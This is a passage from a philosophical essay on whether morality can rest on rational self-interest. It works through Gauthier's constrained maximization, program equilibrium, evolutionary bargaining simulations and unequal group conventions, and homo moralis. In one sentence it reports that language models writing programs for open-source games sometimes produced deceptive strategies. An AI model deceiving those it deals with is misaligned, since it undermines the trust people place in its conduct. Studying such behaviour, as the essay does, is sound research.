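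Gauthier later added a condition that deals with this case. As the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2022) reports it, acting on an intention is never rational if you expect to end up worse off than if you had never formed it. The threat-ignorer would die if he acted on his intention, so he should give in. Rose meets the condition because she gets 2/3 if she hands over her cap. If she had never intended to keep her word, Bill would have refused to deal with her and she would have got 1/3.

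Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) uses the same condition to separate promises from threats. If Rose threatens Bill with something that would hurt them both and he doesn't give in, carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. This gives Gauthier an answer to Carlsmith's complaint about threats.

But the hair-puller meets the condition too, because he is much better off with ten million dollars and a sore scalp than if he had never pressed the button. Anyone who thinks he should leave his hair alone will find the condition too weak. It compares Rose keeping her promise with Rose never having made it, and leaves out her third option of keeping both caps.

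One difference between the cases favours Gauthier. The eccentric pays for the button to be pressed and doesn't care what happens afterwards, whereas Bill hands over his cap only because he predicts that Rose will hand over hers. Carlsmith says this probably affects his intuition. He is fairly comfortable calling it rational to keep a promise like Rose's, but his larger complaint is that Gauthier wants people to keep bargains they never made.

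McClennen defends Rose by describing her choice differently. Before the swap, she can't expect to get both caps, because Bill would foresee the attempt, so her best available plan is to swap. A resolute person adopts the best plan and sticks to it, and adopting it changes which act she prefers when the time comes. McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call Rose constrained. She does what she most prefers, even though she would still rank two caps above one if she considered only the outcomes.

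MacIntosh's *Preference's Progress* (1991) explores the related idea that a rational agent might change her own preferences so that she wants to cooperate. The difficulty with both proposals is that if Rose really prefers to swap, she no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. This seems a fair description of many honest people, who don't feel they are making a sacrifice each time they leave an unguarded wallet alone. But it doesn't show the Foole that he is making a mistake when he prefers both caps and takes them.

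Sugden's defence starts from a game in which nobody is tempted to cheat. Two footballers must each go left or right without talking. If both go left, they have a 10% chance of scoring, and if both go right, 11%. If they go different ways, they have no chance. Obviously they should both go right. But if each asks only what to do given what the other will do, the answer is to go the same way as the other, which doesn't tell either of them which way to go. They solve the problem by asking "What should we do?" Sugden calls this team reasoning and sees Gauthier's constrained maximization as a variety of it, in which each person plays her part in the plan they would all have agreed to.

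The example makes a good case that practical reason involves more than ordinary maximizing. Still, a footballer who expects his teammate to go right has every reason to go right himself, while Rose gains by leaving the team as soon as Bill has done his part.

Capraro and Halpern's *Translucent Players* (2016) avoids the gap between disposition and act by assuming that the other player may detect an intention to cheat. Suppose Rose is sure that Bill means to swap, but thinks that if she decides to cheat, he may notice in time and keep his cap. If she puts the chance of his noticing at one half or more, she expects to do at least as well by being honest. Even a straightforward maximizer would then cooperate. The argument no longer applies once Rose has Bill's cap.

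### Playing again tomorrow

The economist Ken Binmore thinks the whole effort is misdirected. He argues that rational players will cheat in a single prisoner's dilemma, and that people cooperate because most of social life is a repeated game. Critics including Binmore have accused Gauthier of contradicting the basic logic of game theory. Sugden replies that there is no contradiction if the payoffs record what each player would choose if no other agent's choices were involved, since that leaves open what a rational player should do in a game. But even if Gauthier's position is coherent, Binmore's explanation assumes less, because nobody has to act against their interests or read anyone's character as long as people can find out who cheated.

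Suppose Rose and Bill swap caps every day, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other ever cheats. Let *d* be the weight they give to each day compared with the one before. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be another day. Honesty is worth 2/3 a day forever, which adds up to (2/3)/(1 − *d*). Cheating gives Rose 1 today and 1/3 a day afterwards, or 1 + (*d*/3)/(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good when

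2/3 ≥ (1 − *d*) + *d*/3,

which means that *d* must be at least 1/2. If *d* is the chance of another day, Rose has to expect at least one more swap on average.

*The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2023) works out how such thresholds shift when players use other strategies or can't observe each other perfectly. It concludes that lasting cooperation usually requires both a smaller gain from cheating and players who care more about the future, and that it rarely depends on one powerful mechanism.

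Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), varying the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's Gemini models cooperated much less when matches were likely to be short, as a straightforward maximizer would. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, and did very badly against hostile opponents as a result. So capable agents trained by different companies can respond differently to the prospect of future dealings.

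Repeated play has two weaknesses as a foundation for morality. First, if everyone knows which round is the last, a straightforward maximizer cheats in it. Knowing this, he has no reason to behave in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Second, Gauthier would say that someone who behaves well only for the sake of future dealings isn't constraining himself at all.

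The other weakness comes from a result in game theory called the folk theorem. Roughly, it shows that when players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. For Rose and Bill, that minimum is 1/3 a day. Suppose Bill hands over his cap every day, while Rose keeps hers every third day. She averages 7/9 and he averages 4/9. He still does better than with no swaps, so if both are patient enough, the threat to end cooperation can sustain this unequal arrangement as firmly as a fair one.

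Repetition can therefore explain why people keep their rules without explaining why the rules are fair. Binmore has a separate theory of how societies choose among these equilibria.

### Agents that can read each other

Gauthier's case is strongest when people can't hide whether they are disposed to keep agreements. If constrained maximizers always recognize each other (*p* = 1) and are never exploited (*q* = 0), an agent benefits from being one whenever the population includes at least one other, even if they interact only once. Humans can't detect each other's dispositions this reliably, but computer programs sometimes can.

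The philosopher Peter Danielson tried this in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where the players in a prisoner's dilemma were programs that could examine each other before moving. He found Gauthier's constrained maximizer too generous, because it cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, including a naive program that cooperates with everybody. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own. It defects against the naive program, scoring 1 where Gauthier's agent scores 2/3, and still cooperates with its own kind. If the Foole is looking for the disposition that benefits him most, he should choose this one. That disposition doesn't protect an agent that can't make its cooperation conditional.

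Programs that examine each other can have circular conditions. If Rose will swap only if Bill will, and Bill will swap only if Rose will, these conditions don't determine whether they swap. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave each player's program the text of the other's as input. A program can then cooperate if the other text is identical to its own and cheat otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2/3. A player who submits a different one gets 1/3, so neither gains by switching, even though they play only once.

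This solution is brittle, because two equally cooperative programs will cheat each other if one has an extra space in its text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) presents a sturdier one. Its program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S.

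If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes the statement true. This reasoning can be formalised in the proof system, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Their cooperation no longer depends on how the two programs are written, only on what can be proved about their behaviour.

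FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but cheats the unconditional cooperator. Danielson found much the same thing about Gauthier's agent.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, which shows that readable programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, so readable programs make agreements easier to keep but don't make them fairer.

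Language models can now write the programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models submit programs that could read their opponents' code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some simply pursued the highest payoff, and others were deceptive. So open code doesn't guarantee honest play between agents who differ in how well they write and interpret it. A language model's own dispositions are even harder to inspect, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way they can read a ten-line program.

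Deception is a problem for Gauthier's argument because the benefits of constraint depend on *q*, the chance that a cheat goes undetected, staying low, and some people deceive better than others. In his own example, the average cheat fools a constrained maximizer one time in five. If Rose could do so more than about 23% of the time, she would do better as a cheat, assuming everyone else stayed the same. His argument would then give slightly better liars a reason to keep cheating, even though it gives ordinary liars a reason to reform.

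A Gauthierian agent also has less reason to deal honestly with people who are bad at spotting lies, as Carlsmith points out. If Bill is unusually trusting, Rose doesn't need exceptional skill to deceive him. Most people would say that cheating the trusting is worse than cheating the shrewd, but Gauthier's theory gives Rose a better reason to cheat the trusting.

### The wrong kind of reason

Even if Rose could never fool anyone, some philosophers would say that she had missed the point of honesty. Southwood objects that advantage is the wrong kind of reason to act morally.

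Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an egoist who beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's account, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, somewhat like failing to save for retirement. The victim's pain matters only indirectly. It would have led the victim to insist on a rule against beatings, and the egoist had to be someone who keeps such rules to benefit from the rest of the agreement. But people who feel guilty about violence think about the person they hurt, and others don't usually blame a man for saving too little.

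Gauthier can say that his theory explains why it is rational to have a moral disposition, and that people needn't think about the theory when they act on that disposition. A constrained maximizer doesn't work out her advantage each time she keeps a promise. If she did, she would be a straightforward maximizer. Carlsmith used to find the objection decisive but now gives it less weight. A theory that bases morality on caring about the homeless man gives no reason to someone who doesn't care, while Gauthier at least tries to provide one. His theory also allows people to be kind out of concern for others.

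Gauthier gives a fuller reply in "The Liberal Individual", a chapter of *Morals by Agreement*. He thinks that people who cooperate on fair terms will come to care about each other and about what they do together. No member of an orchestra could play a symphony alone. The members might have joined for selfish reasons, but in time they may value the music and their fellow players for their own sake. Each of them can work out that the arrangement is good for them, and these attachments grow once they can rely on it.

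This is plausible about humans, who often become fond of the people they work with, but the argument for constraint was supposed to apply to any rational agent. An agent that never grew fond of anyone would honour its agreements only as far as its disposition to do so had benefited it. Fondness that grows out of cooperation also goes first to the people who take part in it, so it is little help to someone who was never able to join.

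## Simulated populations that learn to divide a resource

Repeated dealings can sustain an unfair division as easily as a fair one, so they don't explain why people so often split things equally. When two strangers in a laboratory divide a windfall that neither has a special claim to, they almost always demand half each. Rational choice doesn't explain this either. In his dissertation, *The Evolution of Distributive Justice* (2000), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander objects that what rational agents would agree to depends on how the theorist describes the agents, their options and their situation. He proposes an "evolutionary contractarianism" instead, in which people try out demands and copy whoever is doing well, and the theorist works out where this leads. This is closer to Hume, who thought conventions grew up gradually, than to Hobbes.

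### Demands of 3, 5 and 7

Most of this work uses the Nash demand game, the game of written demands behind Thrasher's objection to symmetry. Two players have 10 units to divide. If their demands add up to more than 10, both get their disagreement payoff, which is zero for now. Otherwise, each gets what they asked for. As the objection brought out, the game itself doesn't favour an equal split, since any two demands that add up to exactly 10 are in equilibrium.

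Modellers often allow only three demands, such as 3, 5 and 7. The table gives the payoff to the player on the left.

| | Other demands 3 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Demand 5** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Demand 7** | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Now imagine a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. Under the replicator dynamics, a demand spreads in proportion to how well it does compared with the average:

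new share = old share × (average payoff to that demand ÷ average payoff in the population).

Biologists invented this rule to describe reproduction, but it also fits people who imitate success. Suppose a third of the population demands 3, a third demands 5, and a third demands 7. Those who demand 3 always get it. Those who demand 5 get it two thirds of the time, for an average of 3.33, and those who demand 7 get it one third of the time, for an average of 2.33. The population average is 2.89, so the share demanding 5 rises from 33% to 38% in one generation, and the share demanding 7 falls to 27%. With fewer people demanding 7, demanding 5 yields an even higher average in the next generation, and eventually everyone demands 5.

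Once everyone demands 5, a newcomer who asks for 3 gets only 3, and one who asks for 7 gets nothing. No one will imitate either, so the state is stable. A population where everyone demands 3, or everyone demands 7, is unstable. If everyone demanded 3, a newcomer could ask for 7 and get it. If everyone demanded 7, a newcomer who asked for 3 would get it every time, while the others would get nothing except when they met her.

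But there is another stable state, in which some people demand 3, the rest demand 7 and nobody demands 5. Let *l* be the share who demand 3. They always earn 3, while the high demanders earn 7 only when they meet a low demander, so they average 7*l*. Neither group grows at the other's expense when

7*l* = 3, so *l* = 3/7.

Three sevenths of the population demand 3, four sevenths demand 7, and everyone averages 3. If the share of high demanders rises above four sevenths, they meet each other more often and average less than 3, so their share falls. A newcomer who demands 5 succeeds only against the low demanders and averages 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1, so fair demands can't spread.

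This state, which theorists call fractious, is wasteful as well as unequal. In about a third of meetings, two high demanders meet and get nothing, and in nearly a fifth, two low demanders leave 4 units unclaimed. Everyone would do better if the whole population demanded 5, but nobody can bring that about alone.

### How often the equal split wins

The state a population reaches depends on its starting mix of demands. In the 3/5/7 game, demanding 5 yields more than demanding 3 only while fewer than 40% of players demand 7. If half demand 7, 40% demand 3 and 10% demand 5, the fair players die out.

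In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used the replicator dynamics to study how common each outcome would be. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) reports a larger run in which people divide ten dimes and can demand any number of them. The run started from 100,000 randomly chosen populations and continued until each one settled.

| Final state | Populations that reached it | Average earnings, in dimes |
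|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
| Mix of 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
| Mix of 1 and 9 | 38 | 1 |

Fair division won from about 62% of the possible starting points. With coarser or finer units of money, the figure stayed between 57% and 63%, and the most common other outcomes were always the mixes closest to an equal split. So the model tends toward fair or nearly fair division. But 62% is the probability of a fair outcome only if every starting point is equally likely, and nobody knows what mixture of demands early human societies started with.

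The economist Peyton Young got a stronger result. If people occasionally try out a demand at random, enough of them will eventually do so at the same time to move the population out of a mix of unequal demands. Fair division is harder to disrupt, so as these experiments become rarer, the share of time the population spends dividing fairly approaches 100%. Alexander and Skyrms were not satisfied, because the wait can be enormous. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on the mix of 4 and 6, about a third demand 6, and demanding 5 has no advantage until fewer than a fifth do. So 1,334 of the people who demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same moment.

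### Who meets whom

Skyrms also modelled assortative matching, in which people who make the same demand tend to meet each other rather than meeting at random. If a share *s* of the population makes some demand, a person who makes it meets another such person with probability *s* + *e*(1 − *s*), where *e* measures the strength of this tendency. Assortative matching favours fairness because people who demand 5 do well when they meet each other, whereas people who demand 7 get nothing when they do.

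Even a small *e* can destroy the fractious state in the 3/5/7 game. High demanders now meet low demanders less often, so their share of the population falls until their chance of meeting one is back to 3/7. A rare newcomer who demands 5 also meets a low demander with probability 3/7, and she meets another fair player with probability *e*. She averages 5(3/7 + *e*), which is more than 3 if *e* is above about 0.17. Skyrms found a very similar result in a game with demands of a third, a half and two thirds. At *e* = 0.2 the fractious state practically disappeared, and almost every starting point led to equal division. He suggested that this might be the beginning of an explanation of where our concept of justice comes from.

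D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why we should expect people to meet others who play the same strategy. Skyrms had suggested that this happens because offspring stay near their parents. That makes sense for inherited traits, but he also wanted his model to cover people who choose what to demand, and such people would presumably choose their partners too. Fair players would look for each other, greedy players would avoid each other, and modest players wouldn't care whom they met, since they always get the third they demand.

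D'Arms and his colleagues ran simulations with these preferences. When only the fair players sought each other out, at the same strength of 0.2, the fractious state returned. When the greedy players avoided each other to the same degree, the set of starting points leading to that state grew by about 67%. Penalizing both fair and greedy players for being choosy enlarged the set by roughly another 13%, because modest players don't have to search for anyone.

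The 3/5/7 game shows why. If only the fair players seek each other out, a newcomer who demands 5 averages about 2.7, which is less than the 3 that everyone else gets. If the high demanders also avoid each other, they can make up five sevenths of the population instead of four sevenths. The newcomer then averages only 2.1, so the fair players gain nothing by seeking each other out.

Alexander and Skyrms avoided the problem by giving people fixed neighbours. They placed 10,000 people on a square grid. Each person played the ten-dimes game with the eight people around them, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after an average of about 16 generations, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. The exceptions all started with fewer than 17 people who demanded 5.

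Fairness spreads on the grid because fair players just inside the edge of a fair patch earn more than players just outside it who demand 6. Those inside deal only with other fair players, so they earn 5 from each of eight neighbours, or 40. The best-placed player outside who demands 6 gets nothing from his three fair neighbours and 6 from each of at most five neighbours who demand 4, so he earns at most 30. Fair players on the border have no reason to copy him, and the fair patch grows. Alexander and Skyrms concluded that justice is "contagious".

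The result depends on agents dealing with the same neighbours repeatedly, rather than on the rule for copying. When the copying rule stayed the same but everyone got new random neighbours each generation, fair division won only 68% of the time. A gentler copying rule made almost no difference, whether neighbours were fixed or random.

Alexander replied to D'Arms and his colleagues in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* (2000) with a spatial model that converges on fair division more reliably than their model or Skyrms's. His earlier report, *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (1999), called the added correlations "artificial" and proved a sufficient condition for a spatial population to reach fair division. A model on a grid doesn't require the assumption that fair players look for each other, because they end up side by side when people copy their neighbours.

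This is a good answer for villagers who deal with whoever lives next door. It is less convincing for traders who can choose among many partners, because a greedy trader can leave a fair neighbourhood and look for people who ask for little. The philosopher Neil Tennant raised a different objection in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, where he argued that the results change a great deal if the dispositions have a genetic basis. This objection matters less if people learn from each other how much to demand.

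All these models also concern the easiest case of fairness, in which neither person is needier than the other or did more to produce the money. Even if every population learned to split windfalls equally, that wouldn't show how to divide a harvest between someone who worked all summer and someone who was ill.

### A tag that means nothing

The agents in these populations can't tell each other apart. Adding visible groups to the model, which real societies have, removes much of the advantage of fair division.

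Suppose half the population is green and half is yellow. The colours have nothing to do with ability, need or what anyone would get without a deal, but people can see them and remember how each group has behaved. A green person might demand 5 from other greens and a different amount from yellows.

By chance, greens may start out somewhat more demanding towards yellows than yellows are towards greens. Once more than 40% of greens demand 7 from yellows, a yellow gets more on average by asking for 3 than for 5. As yellows learn to ask for 3, greens gain more by demanding 7, so more of them do. In the end, every green demands 7 from yellows and every yellow accepts 3. A yellow who then asked a green for 5 would get nothing, and a green who asked a yellow for 5 would get 5 instead of 7.

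In a population without groups, equal division has the advantage that any two people who meet will divide the whole resource. Unequal division can't do this, because nobody knows who is supposed to ask for more. Colours let people tell, so when a green meets a yellow, they always divide the 10 units exactly, and the unequal convention is as efficient as the equal one.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated 100 people, half with dark tags and half with light ones. Each person remembered the last 20 demands they had faced from each group and usually made the demand that would have earned the most against those. One time in five they chose at random. Nobody in the simulation was prejudiced or used force. In one run, the two groups had learned to treat each other equally after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, members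 of each group split equally among themselves, but the dark group got 70% in dealings with the light group. In a third, the dark group dominated in the same way, while members of the light group also disagreed among themselves over how to split. Axtell, Epstein and Young call this a "divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite".

These were single runs, chosen to illustrate what can happen, and Axtell and his colleagues don't say how often each outcome occurred. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, gives frequencies for demands of 4, 5 and 6 under the replicator dynamics. When the groups were the same size, they reached equal division with each other nearly 60% of the time, about as often as a population with no groups does. In the remaining cases, each group was equally likely to come out ahead. These unequal outcomes differ from a fractious state, where everyone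 earns the same on average and anyone can switch from one demand to the other. Yellows who have learned to accept 4 will go on getting less from greens as long as they are yellow.

Young's long-run argument applies here too. Axtell and his colleagues report that, with a long enough memory and a much larger population, equal treatment within and between groups is the only state that lasts when random choices become rare. But reaching that state may take far longer than any society lasts. Even with a single group of ten people who each remembered 18 encounters, leaving a fractious state took about a million periods. Class divisions lasted so much longer that Axtell and his colleagues didn't try to measure how long.

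O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, argues that because the convention is stable, moral education may not change much. A yellow who learns that the convention is unjust still does best by accepting 3, so enough people have to act differently at once. In the 3/5/7 game, if more than two sevenths of yellows demand 5 from greens, greens do better to ask for 5 too. Until then, yellows who demand 5 get nothing from greens. Gauthier's narrow compliance could work for Bill alone, but a single yellow who refuses a bad deal gains nothing, because greens respond to what yellows usually do.

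The convention also depends on people being unable to change colour. O'Connor describes models by Popa and colleagues in which anyone can adopt a new tag, so yellows turn green and the unequal convention collapses. Such a convention is less likely to develop when people often misjudge which group someone belongs to. Bright and colleagues found that powerful groups learn to pay attention to markers that are clear and hard to change, and they think this helps explain why race became a basis for oppression under capitalism.

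### Why a small group can lose

In Bruner's model, a group can lose out simply because it is small, even though both groups have the same abilities and want the same things. When one group made up 1% of the population, about 62% of his simulations ended with its members accepting 4 from the majority, and fewer than 7% ended with them getting 6.

The cause is that the minority learns faster than the majority. Almost everyone a minority member meets belongs to the majority, so her income depends heavily on how she deals with the majority. Majority members rarely meet the minority, so how they treat minority members has little effect on their own success, and they change their habits slowly.

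If the majority's demands are evenly spread at first, asking for 4 earns 4 on average, asking for 5 earns 3.33 and asking for 6 earns 2. The minority therefore quickly learns to ask for 4. By the time the majority has learned anything about the minority, the minority is already asking for 4, so the majority does best by asking for 6.

This is called the cultural Red King effect, after a similar effect in biology in which the slower-evolving of two species gains the advantage. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The majority's slower learning commits it in a similar way, though by accident.

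O'Connor reports that the effect reverses in the minority's favour when the lowest demand is below 3. If the demands are 1, 5 and 9 and the other side makes each equally often, asking for 1 earns 1 and asking for 9 earns 3 on average, so fast learners have less reason to ask for little. A small group can then learn to ask for a lot before the large group has adjusted. But O'Connor thinks the minority is more often disadvantaged in practice. People who are already poor are hurt more by getting nothing, so they have more reason to settle for a safe low demand. Favouring one's own group also tends to leave the smaller group worse off.

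Bruner found no effect when a fixed fraction of each group chose the best reply to the previous round, because both groups then learned at the same speed. The effect also depends on people recognizing each other's group. When the minority made up 25% of the population, the effect held only if people did this correctly more than 95% of the time.

Mohseni and colleagues, whose experiment O'Connor cites in her survey, tested the effect on 112 people. They divided each session of eight players into a majority of six and a minority of two, without telling anyone that there were groups. In each of 100 rounds, each minority member bargained for real money with a randomly chosen majority member, so majority members played only about one round in three. Players could demand only 4 or 6, because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to equal splits.

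In the first 20 rounds, the two groups asked for 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the minority did so 69% of the time and the majority 50%. In nine of the fourteen sessions, the minority asked for 4 more often than the majority did. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the experimenters called it suggestive because there were only fourteen sessions. It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain if players could ask for 5.

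### How power shifts the convention

In the models described so far, everyone gets nothing when the demands add up to more than the resource. In real life, some people have something to fall back on if bargaining fails. When simulations include this advantage, it affects what the agents learn to demand, even if it was gained through the kind of force that Gauthier's proviso rules out.

Suppose that when a deal between a green and a yellow fails, the green gets 2 and the yellow still gets 0. Suppose also that both groups' demands are evenly spread at first.

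| Demand | Average for a yellow | Average for a green |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 3.67 |

A yellow does worst by asking for 7, and a green does worst by asking for 3. Asking for 7 yields more than asking for 3 for a yellow only if more than three sevenths of greens ask for 3, whereas for a green the threshold is one fifth of yellows. Greens therefore have less reason to learn to make low demands, and yellows who keep meeting greens with higher demands learn to accept less.

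Bruner and O'Connor modelled this in 2018 and found that the group with the better disagreement point usually ends up with the larger share, and that the gap grows with the difference in power. A powerful group can still lose through accidents of early learning. But O'Connor later built a model in which doing well improves a group's later disagreement point. There, one group always ended up with a lasting advantage, and it was very likely to be the one that had started with more power.

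A whole group can benefit from the power of a few members. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) gave only some members of a group the better disagreement point. Even one powerful member made it more likely that everyone in the group would come out ahead, because people on the other side learned to accommodate that member and then did the same with others who shared the tag.

The reverse can happen to a powerful member of a group that has lost out. LaCroix and O'Connor use this to explain why women who earn as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework. Economists had argued that women do more because they would be worse off after a divorce, which suggests that these women should do about half. But if the division of housework follows a convention about men and women in general, one woman's salary won't do much to change it.

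### People who never make a demand

O'Connor connects these results with two criticisms of social contract theory. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that the tradition had ignored how much men's domination of women shapes societies' rules for dividing things. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the philosopher Charles Mills similarly argued that philosophers had described contracts among free and equal people, while actual societies privileged one race and oppressed another.

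The simulations support part of this criticism. Groups can fall into unequal conventions if people notice social categories, treat members of different categories differently and learn to do what benefits them. Nearly every society meets these conditions. This counts against the convergence claim, because when two identical groups are in the same circumstances, a few early encounters can determine which one ends up advantaged. Agents who learned this way in different places could end up with opposite rules about who owes what to whom, each of them stable.

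Gauthier can condemn such a convention, because greens and yellows are in the same position and his bargaining rule would give them 5 each. But his proviso wouldn't help the yellows, since nobody made them worse off before the bargain. They would get nothing without the greens, and now they get 3. O'Connor makes a related point about Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution is just if it arises from just steps. Nobody in the simulations steals or threatens, yet one group ends up with more than twice as much as the other for no good reason.

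Mills's own claim is darker than anything in these models, as O'Connor acknowledges. His racial contract is an agreement among white people that excludes everyone else. White people didn't bargain with the people they enslaved over how to divide resources. The game, however, assumes that each side needs the other's agreement. A yellow who accepts 3 units in a 7–3 split is badly treated, but she gets those units because a green who demands too much gets nothing.

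If we drop that assumption and let greens take all 10 units whatever yellows demand, a green's income no longer depends on how yellows behave, so greens never learn to ask for less. The same is true with a being that can't make demands, such as an animal or an infant. A person who gives it 3 units keeps 7, while a person who gives it nothing keeps all 10. Under the replicator dynamics, people who give nothing spread until those who give have disappeared, unless generosity brings some other benefit or selection also shapes what people care about.

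## Moral preferences that survive selection

In these simulations, selection acts directly on what each agent does. But people mostly act on their preferences, and the same preference can leave them worse off in one deal and better off in another. Someone who can't bear unfairness may turn down money today and get better offers for years afterwards.

Economists study which moral preferences survive selection with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, traces to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari. In such a model, each outcome gives an agent a utility and a material payoff, such as food or money. She chooses by utility, which reflects how much she likes the outcome, but the material payoff determines how fast her type spreads. An agent can care about fairness for its own sake, but her type will spread only if caring about it increases her material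 payoff.

Güth and Yaari applied this to the ultimatum game. Suppose Rose has 10 units to divide, and Bill dislikes low offers so much that he would refuse anything under 4. If Rose knows this, she offers him 4, whereas she would offer 1 to someone who cared only about the units. Bill gets 3 extra units because of his dislike of low offers, without having to refuse one. If Rose doesn't know, she may offer 1, which Bill would refuse, leaving him with nothing. Like Gauthier's case for constraint, this argument depends on people being able to tell what others are disposed to do.

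### Acting as if the other will do the same

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, take the harder case in which everyone's preferences are hidden. They let almost any preferences compete, including selfish, altruistic and egalitarian ones, and find that one family stands out. They call an agent with such preferences homo moralis. Her utility is

*u* = (1 − *κ*) *π*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* *π*(*x*, *x*),

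where *π*(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from doing *x* when the other person does *y*. The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what she would get if the other person acted as she does. The weight *κ*, her degree of morality, runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for one who follows Kant's advice to act only on principles she could want everyone to follow.

Suppose Rose is such an agent and has to decide whether to hand over her cap. The table shows her utility in each case.

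| | Bill hands over his cap | Bill keeps his cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose hands over her cap** | 2/3 | 2*κ*/3 |
| **Rose keeps her cap** | 1 − 2*κ*/3 | 1/3 |

In both columns, she prefers to hand over her cap when *κ* is more than 1/2, even if she is sure that Bill will cheat, and to keep it when *κ* is less. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent. With other payoffs the change can be gradual. In a prisoner's dilemma that Alger and Weibull use as an example, agents always cheat when *κ* is below 1/4, always cooperate when it is above 2/3, and cooperate some of the time in between.

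In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) ridicules the idea that it is rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because that would be best if everybody did it. Rose can cooperate without believing this. She knows her choice has no effect on Bill's, but she likes acting in a way that would work out well if he did the same.

She also doesn't have to care about Bill. Alger and Weibull illustrate this with an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two people each choose A or B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose the same, both get nothing. In a country where everyone chooses A, a selfish visitor will choose B to get 1, which gives the local person 2. A visitor with *κ* = 1 will choose at random, because that is the best rule if both people follow it. The local person then gets only 1 on average, so the locals would rather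 meet the selfish visitor.

### How much morality selection favours

In this model, the degree of morality that survives depends on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, *σ*. When a few newcomers with different preferences enter a large population, *σ* is the chance that a newcomer meets another newcomer, in the limit as their share of the population shrinks to zero. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if newcomers meet only each other. Their main theorem is that the stable degree of morality, *κ*, equals *σ*.

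The reason is fairly simple. If the residents do *x* and the newcomers do *y*, the newcomers' average material payoff is

(1 − *σ*) *π*(*y*, *x*) + *σ* *π*(*y*, *y*).

This equals the utility that a homo moralis with *κ* = *σ* would get from doing *y*. Residents with that degree of morality already maximize this amount, so newcomers who behave differently can't earn more than the residents do. The theorem requires that these residents have only one best response to their own behaviour. Alger and Weibull also show that residents who behave differently from such a homo moralis can be invaded, as long as their behaviour is uniquely determined and newcomers of every kind can appear.

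If people meet at random, *σ* is 0. If they also can't see each other's preferences, the stable agent in this model is purely selfish, so selection doesn't support moral motives. Rose and Bill would swap caps only if *σ* were above 1/2. Full siblings who each take their values from one parent at random have a *σ* of exactly 1/2, and half-siblings have 1/4. Alger and Weibull also imagine business students who go into partnership after graduating. If classes have 100 students, a new ethics course influences 40 students in one class, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, *σ* is about 0.2. These graduates would become somewhat moral but would still cheat each other when swapping caps.

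A modest *κ* can matter more in other situations. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people has 100 units and which has 20. The richer one may give some away, and each person's material payoff is the logarithm of what they end up with. An agent with *κ* = 0.2 gives nothing, one with *κ* = 1/2 gives 20, and one with *κ* = 1 gives 40, which leaves them equal.

The theorem gives the convergence claim some support, because populations that start with very different preferences can end up acting on the same formula. But *κ* will differ wherever patterns of meeting differ. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market. If people can see which group others belong to, and new values start within a single group, the stable degree of morality between groups is zero. In the business school example, the degree of morality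 would be about 0.39 between classmates and 0 towards everyone else. Greens and yellows who had evolved this way would have no moral motive to abandon an unequal convention.

### Disliking inequality

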